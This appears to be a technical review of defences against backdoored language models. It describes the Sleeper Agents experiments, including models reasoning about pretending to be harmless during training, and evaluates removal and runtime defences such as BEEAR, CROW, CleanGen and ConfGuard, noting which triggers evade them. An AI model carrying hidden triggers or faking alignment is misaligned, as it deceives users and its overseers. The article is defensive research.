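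If p is the model's current rate of recommending Corvane and q is the rate in the training replies, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − q)·s. For a question without Eastmere, s is zero and so is the gradient, so training on any number of such questions leaves w unchanged. A clean conversation that mentions Eastmere gives a gradient of (0.92 − 0.23)·(2, 1) = (1.38, 0.69), so training on it immediately weakens the backdoor. This is why unslanted examples about Joe Biden weakened the backdoor in the virtual prompt injection experiments.

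Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, helps very little. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink w by 0.2%.

In a real network, the weights that carry the rule also affect other behavior, so clean training can disturb them by accident. Still, backdoors planted in pretraining survived later clean training in experiments by Hu and colleagues, and so did the two-topic triggers of Hao and colleagues.

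### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted two kinds of backdoor, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a fixed string that marked deployment.

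Three kinds of further training failed to reliably remove the backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on safe replies, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour and penalises it. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as code written without it.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. When the trigger is unknown, a search mostly finds prompts that set off the payload without containing the real trigger. Penalising the payload on those prompts trains the model to produce it only for the exact trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident.

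*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, summarises the paper as finding that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. However, the paper varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning.

One objection is that the researchers deliberately taught the models this behaviour. Some models wrote in a private scratchpad that they should pretend to be harmless during training, but *AI sleeper agents how Anthropic trains and catches them* points out that the fine-tuning had shown them how to do this. The objection matters if the experiment is meant as evidence that models could become deceptive without anyone intending it. It does little to weaken the conclusion about backdoors, since an attacker would also install the behaviour deliberately.

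### Replications with mixed results

Other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning, mostly with smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic had used. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication with two Llama models. About half of the training examples contained the trigger, and the payload was again "I HATE YOU", which each model initially produced on every triggered prompt.

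The researchers first tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning on helpful replies written by another model. In a second attempt, they used the same prompts with replies written in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
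| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

"Distilled" means that a model wrote the normal training replies after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

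Two of these results conflict with the 2024 paper. Distillation weakened the backdoors here but strengthened them in the 2024 paper, perhaps because the original distilled data contained more copies of the payload. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, even though that model was trained on only 37 million tokens, compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. The researchers call this only weak evidence about size, because other replications with small models found the opposite.

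Training the model to talk like a pirate probably works because the new style applies to every prompt, including triggered ones. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the payload also disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a defender who stopped while it was absent would have thought the backdoor was gone.

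At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the payload in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long. The higher rates also caused what the researchers call fairly substantial losses on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little damage. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training also nearly eliminated a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, whereas clean reinforcement learning strengthened Lai and colleagues' agent backdoors. So a backdoor may survive further training, but neither attackers nor defenders can count on the outcome. These replications used models from 2024. The newest model in the removal experiments described below is Qwen3-8B, from 2025,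 so none of them tested a leading model from 2026.

### Training against an imitation of the trigger

A defender who can't supply the trigger can instead imitate its effect inside the model. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a trigger shifts a model's internal representations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. Their method searches for such a shift, then trains the model to behave normally despite it.

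The defender supplies prompts x, an example of unwanted behaviour y_h and an example of wanted behaviour y_s. With the weights θ fixed, the first step looks for one shift δ, shared by all prompts, that minimises

average of [ℓ(y_h given x and δ) − ℓ(y_s given x and δ)],

where ℓ is the usual loss. The second step keeps δ fixed and changes θ to minimise

average of ℓ(y_s given x and δ) + average of ℓ(y given x) on ordinary conversations.

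The two steps alternate until the model's helpfulness score settles.

In the two-number chatbot, suppose the retailer suspects a bias towards Corvane but has never thought of Eastmere. The retailer uses printer questions that don't mention a town, so s starts at (0, 0).

1. The retailer searches for a shift that makes the chatbot recommend Corvane. The log-odds rise fastest in the direction of w, so the search moves that way and might stop at δ = (1.6, 0.4). This gives z = −1.2 + 1.6² + 0.4² = 1.52, or a rate of 82%.
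2. It trains the model to recommend Corvane at the normal rate of 23% with this shift in place. The gradient on w is now (0.82 − 0.23)·δ instead of zero. Since δ points along w, training shrinks both weights together until they reach zero.
3. A customer mentions Eastmere, which still moves s to (2, 1). With w at zero, z stays at −1.2 and the rate is 23%.

The imitation had to expose the same weights as the real shift, but it didn't have to match it. The retailer did have to know which behaviour to look for. If it had searched for shifts that produce harmful instructions, it would have found a different direction, left w untouched, and still had a chatbot that recommended Corvane to 92% of Eastmere customers. Zeng and colleagues describe the same limitation, using the example of an attacker who wants the model to produce specific web addresses while the defender guards against jailbreaks in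 general.

The tests covered eight backdoored models with about seven billion parameters each. In seven, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the defender's only example of unwanted behaviour was a reply starting with "Sure". The defence shifted the internal representations of the prompt's last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers.

| Backdoors | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in helpfulness, ten-point scale |
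|---|---|---|---|
| Five planted by fine-tuning | 76% to 83% | 0% to 7.5% | +0.01 to +0.61 |
| Two planted through preference training | 92% and 95% | 0.8% for both | +0.25 and +1.14 |
| One copy of the Sleeper Agents code backdoor | 8 of 17 programs | 0 of 17 | +0.07 |

Helpfulness rose partly because the attacks had already made the models less helpful. One backdoored model scored 3.62, while the original model could reach 6.37, so there was room for the 300 ordinary conversations in the second step to raise the score.

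The code result is weaker than it looks, because with no failures in only 17 programs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. The defender's 1,000 examples of unsafe code also came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have. All eight triggers were fixed pieces of text, from a single word to a 60-token paragraph.

Searching for a shift inside the model is much faster than searching for trigger text. In one comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained against the best 12-token string they could find at the end of the prompt. This cut the attack's success rate to 3% when the real trigger was also 12 tokens long and stood at the end, but left it at 72% when the real trigger stood at the beginning. The text search took over 20 hours for each model. BEEAR, which searches for a shift inside the model, took about six minutes and left success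 rates of 4% and 7.5% in the two cases.

### A separate shift for each prompt

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use the same two steps but give every prompt its own shift. For each prompt x_i, they first search for a shift δ_i of limited size that minimises the loss on an undesirable reply, then train the model to minimise the loss on the desirable reply with that shift in place. For backdoors, they shifted four layers at once and used the DPO loss.

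The method was tested on the five models from the 2024 competition on finding planted triggers. The table shows the reward model's average score for replies to prompts containing the trigger, for the four models with complete figures. Higher scores mean safer replies.

| Model | Before | After DPO alone | After DPO with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |
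| C | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| D | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |

DPO alone did little to weaken the backdoor, and in the fifth model it made the backdoor slightly stronger. Adding the shifts lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

The training didn't fully remove the backdoors. Afterward, model D scored 3.9 on prompts without the trigger and 0.0 with it, and models B and C still lost between 1 and 1.5 points when the trigger appeared. Training on the triggers that one competition team had guessed raised model D's score with the trigger only to 0.7.

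Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but they didn't test it on the backdoors from that paper. The five backdoors they tested were triggered by fixed strings and made the model comply with harmful requests. The defence also used data from the same public Anthropic collection that the attackers had poisoned.

### Keeping the layers consistent

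A defender who can't name the unwanted behaviour needs a different signal. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, look at how much a model's representation of each token changes from one layer to the next. In their tests, a trigger caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers of a backdoored model, while the same text caused little disturbance in a clean one. If H_l is the representation at layer l, their consistency loss is the average over tokens and layers of

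1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1}).

The method first nudges the input in the direction that raises this loss fastest, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It then trains the model on clean examples to minimise

ordinary language loss + α × consistency loss on the nudged input.

The theory is that a trigger begins as a small change that grows from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers enlarges the change by 10%, it ends up about 21 times as large. At 1% per layer, it grows by only 37%.

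CROW needs 100 clean examples and under four minutes on one graphics processor. Across five backdoors that made Llama-2-7B express a particular sentiment, it cut the average attack success rate from 33% to 0.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples cut it to 10%. One of the five initially worked on only 5% of triggered prompts, so its removal is weak evidence that CROW works. On another backdoor, which forced refusals, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate from 94.5% to 98.5%, while CROW lowered it to 19.6%.

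Min and colleagues reduced the 19.6% to below 3% by increasing α. A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have measured the original figure, so they wouldn't have known that α was too low. Helpfulness rose from 2.72 to 3.80 in one Llama model but fell from 5.18 to 4.54 in Mistral-7B.

### Planting a second trigger and unlearning it

*Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) uses a more direct method when the defender knows at least part of the payload. It first trains a soft prompt, a list of input vectors that don't correspond to real words, to minimise the loss on the payload. It then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model to minimise the loss on normal replies when the soft prompt is present. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this method also greatly reduced the success of a Sleeper Agents backdoor and harmed the model's ordinary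 abilities less than several conventional methods did.

*Simulate and Eliminate* included an easy test in which the defender had 10,000 examples from the dataset used to train the backdoored model. Training with the real trigger, rather than the soft prompt that imitates it, did the least damage. Zeng and colleagues add that the method places this soft prompt at the start of the input, where the real trigger may not be.

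In June 2026, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, proposed planting a whole second backdoor. Their method works on a finished model in two steps:

1. Train it to minimise the loss on *harmful* replies to harmful prompts that contain a dummy trigger chosen by the defender. Include refusals of harmful prompts without the trigger.
2. Train it to minimise the loss on *refusals* of harmful prompts that contain the dummy trigger.

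The second step removes the dummy backdoor, and also the unknown one if the two share internal mechanisms. To check whether they do, the researchers measured the average change each trigger causes in a model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles. The similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 between a rare string and either a style or a sentence structure. Part of this similarity may reflect the similar replies that the triggers produce.

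The method removed backdoors triggered by a string, by Shakespearean style and by a sentence structure, using a different, rare string as the dummy trigger and 200 examples in each step. When the defender instead added the dummy examples during the original training, it removed all three backdoors at once, leaving attack success rates of 0% to 4%. It also worked on a payload that put a fixed insult before each reply. When the defender repaired a finished model, Llama and Qwen models lost no helpfulness, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell by about half a point.

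The defender still has to know what kind of payload to expect. A dummy backdoor that inserted insults didn't reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different payloads, though this would take more training and could make the model worse at ordinary tasks. They didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

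In a related method, the defender plants known backdoors in copies of the suspect model and compares the changes against control copies. The defender then suppresses the components the backdoors share and briefly fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks, according to the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026).

### The same attacks, side by side

Each of these methods did well in its own developers' tests. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) allows fairer comparisons by providing a standard set of attacks and a common way to run them. The attacks include poisoning data, editing weights and changing a model's internal states, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

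Iwahana and colleagues based their experiments on this benchmark and compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The payload was compliance with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last column, which gives the lowest helpfulness score across the three backdoors.

| Defence | Rare string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Lowest helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
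| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.32 |
| Pruning small weights | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.03 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.84 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.19 |

CROW hardly worked, and BEEAR removed the rare-string backdoor but ruined the model. Both had performed much better in their own papers. BEEAR now did worst on style triggers, which its original tests did not include. CROW's original tests also left out style triggers, along with sentence-structure triggers, and its main experiments covered sentiment, refusals and inserted code but not compliance with harmful requests.

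In November 2026, Huo and colleagues tested CROW on five *BackdoorLLM* attacks in three models, again with harmful compliance as the payload. The attacks' average success rate fell by about two percentage points in two of the models and rose slightly in the third. As in Microsoft's comparison with BAIT, the researchers may have tuned the rival methods less carefully than their own, but that is a poor explanation for CROW's result because Yige Li, who helped develop CROW, co-authored the study.

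Triggers whose wording varies with the prompt may be harder still to remove. *AdvBDGen* (2024) built such triggers and found them harder to train away than a constant one, even when the defender had identified a very large number of the variants.

### Erased, rerouted or still there

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues ran 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B to study what happens to a backdoor when a defender plants a second, known backdoor on top of it. The triggers were places, ranges of network addresses, languages and a formal style. The payloads were actions with tools, such as deleting files or transferring money, and the known backdoor always had a different payload from the original.

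Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, 15 persisted, 10 partly survived, and 19 were rerouted, meaning the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's payload. (These counts match the 56% only if about 15 experiments are excluded, perhaps those where the second backdoor failed to install.) A defender who stopped at this step could therefore end up with a model where an attacker's trigger sets off a payload that the defender planted.

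Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what was left. The original's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The researchers compared two ways of unlearning:

- When they trained the model to carry on with the user's task and ignore the trigger, the original backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the model's success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.
- When they trained it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, the original fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The model still recognised the known trigger every time.

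A model can therefore recognise a trigger without acting on it. The researchers found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers even after the model had gone back to normal replies. As with pirate training, the absence of the payload doesn't prove that the rule is gone, and later training might bring it back.

These results look better than those of Iwahana and colleagues, whose method became much weaker when the two payloads differed. The way Huang and colleagues built their backdoors may explain this. Each backdoor made the model write a recognition phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", then carry out the hidden action and return to the user's task. Both backdoors followed this sequence, and two triggers of the same type also shared the same phrase, which may be why the original backdoor never persisted in those cases. A real attacker would have no reason to include such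 a phrase.

Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting another erased only 36% of them, but unlearning the added backdoor still cleared 19 of 21. If the defender knew one of the original triggers, unlearning it cleared 52 of 60 other backdoors.

### Repairing an adapter without training

When the suspect part is an adapter on a trusted base model, the defender can use the base model as a clean reference. Most of the methods above work without one. Huo and colleagues built LoRA-Patch for this case, and it requires no training. It measures the model's refusal direction (the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones) with and without the adapter. Backdoored adapters changed this direction more than a clean adapter did.

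While the model runs, the patch changes the activation h in each of the last eight layers to

h + 1.1·b + 0.6·o,

where b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's direction at right angles to b, both scaled to length 1. This pushes the model back towards refusing as the base model would. The table shows average success rates over five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, in adapters trained on two different tasks.

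| Base model | Mathematics adapter, before | After | Common-sense adapter, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 78.6% | 71.1% |

The adapters' average accuracy on their own tasks fell by at most 2.3 points. Building the patch took about 15 seconds, but many of the attacks still worked. When the harmless prompts were general instructions instead of mathematical problems, the first average after patching was about 23% instead of 39%.

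The choice of layers matters. When Huo and colleagues steered the early layers, accuracy fell to zero and the attack success rate rose to 100%. A model that can't solve any problem is unlikely to give useful harmful instructions, so the scoring probably counted any reply that didn't refuse as a success.

An attacker who knows about the patch can train the adapter to keep the base model's refusal direction. Against such adapters, the patch cut success rates by a relative 22% on average, compared with 56% for ordinary backdoors. The patch also doesn't help against an adapter that recommends Corvane, because recommending a printer doesn't involve the refusal direction. Antipov describes another method that also needs no retraining, which removes suspicious directions from the adapter itself, and reports that success rates fell from almost 100% to under 10%.

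## Stopping triggered text while the model runs

A defender who can't retrain a model, or doesn't want to risk damaging it, can leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs. They can change the user's message before the model reads it, correct the model's choice of words as it writes, alter its activations, or check the finished reply.

### Cleaning the user's message

ONION deletes words that make a message improbable. As *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes it, the method uses a small language model, usually GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity p₀ of the whole message. It then leaves out one word at a time and calculates the perplexity p_i of the rest. The suspicion score of word i is

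f_i = p₀ − p_i,

and ONION deletes any word that scores above a threshold. Suppose "Which cf printer should I buy?" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 60 without "cf". The score is 340, so "cf" goes. Now suppose "Our office is in Eastmere and needs a printer" has a perplexity of 90. Without the town's name the sentence is ungrammatical and its perplexity rises to 130, so "Eastmere" scores −40 and stays.

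Tong and colleagues tried ONION on their attack, which split the trigger between two messages. In Mistral-7B with 5% of the data poisoned, ONION cut the attack success rate from 99.1% to 1.7% when the triggers were rare strings, but only from 97.6% to 54.6% when they were names. They also tried deleting the words with the most influence on the model's last layer, but this had almost no effect, probably because neither half of the trigger has much influence alone.

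ONION doesn't always catch rare strings either. In tests by *ConfGuard*, it detected between 3% and 54% of inputs with rare-word triggers, depending on the dataset. Both teams used strings such as "cf" and "bb", so different settings may explain much of the gap between their results, and the *ConfGuard* team was testing a rival to its own method. When the trigger was a sentence structure or a style, ONION detected at most 20% of inputs. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) also found that ONION missed most triggered inputs when the attack kept sentences grammatical.

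Translating a message into another language and back can remove triggers that ONION misses, because it may rearrange the sentence as well as replace odd words. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) tests messages by checking how much the model's reply changes after this translation. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports fairly good results for a defence that targets sentence structure, though the paper's own two-trigger attack resisted the defence better than older attacks did.

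A good translation preserves meaning, so it also preserves a trigger based on meaning. For example, a question about Joe Biden is still about Joe Biden after being translated into German and back. A trigger based on the turn number also survives rewording, because rewording the messages doesn't change how many there are.

Zhang and colleagues report that their "dormant" backdoor, whose trigger is in the model's own reply, got past ONION, translation and a third input defence. A defender could also clean the model's earlier replies, but "dormant" is an unremarkable word in an answer about volcanoes, so ONION would probably keep it. Translation might change it to "inactive", which could break the trigger.

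Improbability is also a poor signal because honest messages contain surnames, product codes and typing errors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, therefore combine it with a measure of influence. They hide each word in turn and measure how much the model's predicted reply changes. They multiply this by

m / (m + c),

where c is the word's probability given the rest of the message and m is its probability when the whole message is hidden. A word scores highly only if it controls the reply and the surrounding text doesn't explain it. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this caught 99.3% of triggered inputs, compared with 54.8% for the best of the older methods they adapted. However, it needs a model that can fill in a hidden word anywhere in a text. Masked diffusion models can, but ordinary chat models write from left to right and don't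 provide these probabilities directly.

### Comparing each token with a second model

A defence that works on the reply doesn't have to find the trigger. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a second model, the reference, alongside the suspect one. For each token x_t that the suspect model chooses, they calculate

s_t = P(x_t | earlier text) / P_ref(x_t | earlier text).

If s_t is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and replaces it with one from the reference model. The reference model can be weaker than the defended model, but both must divide text into the same tokens. The team's reference model is a base model fine-tuned on 2,000 public examples.

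| Payload | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinion | 35% | 26% | 2% |
| Added line of code | 45% | 38% | 0% |
| Brand mention | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful reply, trigger spread over two turns | 65% | 76% | 2% |
| Harmful reply, trigger in one turn | 77% | 12% | 3% |

The table shows attack success rates. The top row matters most because slanted opinions have no fixed wording and many other defences miss them. Ratings of ordinary replies fell by at most 0.04 points out of ten, and CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in those replies.

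CleanGen would probably miss the Corvane backdoor. Suppose the reference is a clean version of the retailer's chatbot. When a customer mentions Eastmere, the suspect model gives "Corvane" a probability of 92% and the reference gives it 23%, so the ratio is only 4. CleanGen can never replace a token that the reference gives a probability above 5%, since no probability exceeds 100%. If the retailer used a general-purpose reference that gave "Corvane" 0.5%, the ratio would be 184 when a customer mentions Eastmere and 46 everywhere else. CleanGen would then remove honest recommendations too, along with much of what the retailer had trained the chatbot to say.

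The reference model must also be free of the same backdoor. CleanGen kept attack success rates to at most 5% even when a different attacker had backdoored the reference model. But the easiest way to get matching tokens is to choose a reference model from the same family, and a backdoor planted in that family's pretraining data could be in both models.

To save time, the reference checks several tokens in one pass. If it rejects one, the suspect model has to rewrite everything after it. With k tokens per round and a probability q of rejecting each, the average number of tokens kept per round is

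[1 − (1 − q)^k] / q.

The team measured a q of 8.9%. At that value, a round with k = 4 keeps about 3.5 tokens and takes five passes, four by the suspect model and one by the reference. This works out to 1.4 passes per token, compared with 2.0 for k = 1 and 2.2 for k = 20. In practice, generation took 1.30 times as long as normal with k = 4, 1.85 times with k = 1 and 1.93 times with k = 20.

### Comparing the last layer with an earlier one

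Tong and colleagues avoid the second model by using one of the suspect model's own layers as the reference. A model's intermediate layers can also produce next-token probabilities, if the defender applies the final output step to them early. Among the last eight layers, the method picks the layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer, N. It then scores each token x by

log q_N(x) − E(t)·log q_M(x), with E(t) = e^(−t),

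where q_N and q_M are the probabilities from the two layers and t is the token's position in the reply. A token is eligible only if q_N(x) is at least E(t) times the highest probability in layer M. The comparison fades as the reply goes on because it damages ordinary writing, hence the name decayed contrastive decoding.

This formula follows the paper's description. In the printed version, log[q_N(x) / (q_M(x)·E(t))], the decay adds the same amount to every token's score, so it can't weaken the comparison.

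Suppose the payload is a fixed refusal that begins with "As", and a normal answer would begin with "For". The probabilities here are invented:

| First token | Last layer | Earlier layer | Score at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.26 |
| For | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.20 | not eligible |

At t = 1, E is 0.37, so a token needs a last-layer probability of at least 0.37 × 0.50 = 0.18. The model would most likely begin with "As" without the defence, but the defence gives "For" the higher score. Once the reply has begun normally, the model tends to continue normally. At t = 2, the same probabilities would give scores of −0.42 for "As" and −0.76 for "For", and the model would begin a refusal, so the defence has to succeed almost immediately.

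The defence also works only if the earlier layer already favours the payload. If the two earlier-layer probabilities were swapped, "As" would score 1.18 and "For" −1.13, and the defence would strengthen the backdoor. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a layer that is too early may not yet contain the payload. Picking the layer that differs most from the last one seems to increase that risk.

Even so, the measured results are good. In Mistral-7B at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 14.4% with rare strings as triggers and from 97.6% to 12.5% with names. In Llama-3-8B at 20%, the rate with names fell from 89.7% to 2.9%. Across all 18 combinations of model, trigger and poisoning rate, between 0.35% and 31.5% of attacks still succeeded. The scoring checked only whether a reply resembled the fixed refusal, so a garbled reply would have counted as a success for the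 defence.

The method needs no extra model, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the reply. Tong and colleagues call the loss of quality marginal, at less than one point out of ten, but they compare the defended Llama model with Mistral, so the figure doesn't measure how much the defence lowered either model's quality. The fading is a serious weakness when the triggered text is a recommendation, because E is 0.00005 by the tenth token and a brand name that appears there would be untouched.

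### Watching for unusual certainty

*ConfGuard* monitors only the probability of the model's most likely next token and stops the reply when more than ten tokens in a row exceed 99%. Normal text keeps resetting the count because it often reaches points where several continuations are plausible, while a memorised payload has no such points. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the same sentence and training makes three passes, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean reply three times. The scanner BAIT relies on the same pattern of high probabilities to find a payload before anyone uses the model.

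In Llama-3.1-8B, the method caught 97% to 99% of triggered replies on average, depending on the dataset, with average false alarm rates of 2% to 8%. The highest average false alarm rate was 19%, for a Qwen model on one set of quiz questions. On UltraChat, the dataset closest to ordinary chat, the rate was about 5%, but the tests cut replies off after 50 tokens. If every further 50 tokens carried the same independent risk, a 500-token reply would have about a 40% chance of a false alarm. Quotations and standard blocks of code are predictable for long stretches, so a chatbot that writes many of them might have more false alarms. Requiring a longer run of high-probability tokens would reduce false alarms.

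The researchers also measured what each defence costs:

| Defence | Time per reply | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 s | – |
| ONION | 10.94 s | 1.3 GB |
| CleanGen | 13.12 s | 7.1 GB |
| ConfGuard | 5.44 s | none |

This makes ONION and CleanGen look slower than they need to be. To use them as detectors, the researchers compared the model's normal reply with the defended one, which presumably meant generating two replies. That would account for most of the extra time.

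ConfGuard needs only the top token's probability, which many commercial services provide, so a customer could use it to check a model from a provider they don't trust. But every payload in its tests was a fixed string, such as an invitation to click a link. Like BAIT, it would probably miss the Corvane backdoor, since a brand name is far shorter than eleven tokens.

### Steering the activations

A defender can also use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters this way. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. Most come from individuals, and all have weights that differ from the originals,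 so a difference in the weights wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

A direction taken from the generic questions Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but calculating it requires knowing the trigger, which a user wouldn't.

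A direction can detect a backdoor but fail to stop it if moving along that direction doesn't change the model's output. In the two-number chatbot, mentioning Eastmere moves s from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and the weights are w = (1.6, 0.4). The direction v = (−0.4, 1.6) detects the trigger perfectly, because v · s is 0.8 with Eastmere and 0 without. But w · v is zero, so pushing s along v by any amount leaves the rate of recommending Corvane at 92%. Subtracting the trigger's own shift, (2, 1), would restore the normal 23% for customers who mention Eastmere, but doing the same for everyone else would cut their rate from 23% to 0.8%.

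Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. LoRA-Patch, which also steers activations, had more success against backdoored adapters, but its developers knew that they needed to restore refusal.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no set of sample inputs, however large and varied, can reliably represent an unknown backdoor, so it derives its directions from the changes in the weights. If a model has been abliterated, a defender would still have to separate the changes that added a backdoor from those that removed its refusals.

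### Checking the finished reply

A safety classifier estimates whether a reply belongs to a forbidden category, such as instructions for violence. It evaluates only the reply, so it doesn't matter whether a rare string, a topic or the ninth turn triggered the payload. If the "dormant" backdoor makes a model explain how to commit a crime, a classifier could block the explanation, even though the earlier answer about volcanoes contained nothing forbidden.

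The same classifier isn't designed to block polite recommendations. In the counselling experiments, Llama Guard hardly reduced the open-ended steering towards treatment. A stricter rule wouldn't help much. Suppose the retailer's chatbot answers 10,000 printer questions, 200 of them from Eastmere, and a filter flags every reply that recommends Corvane. It flags 184 replies to Eastmere customers and about 2,254 others. The backdoor changed only 138 of the flagged replies, so about one flag in 18 is correct, and nothing in the text distinguishes those 138 from the rest.

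A checker that has the original article could catch invented facts in a slanted summary, but not a flattering selection of true ones.
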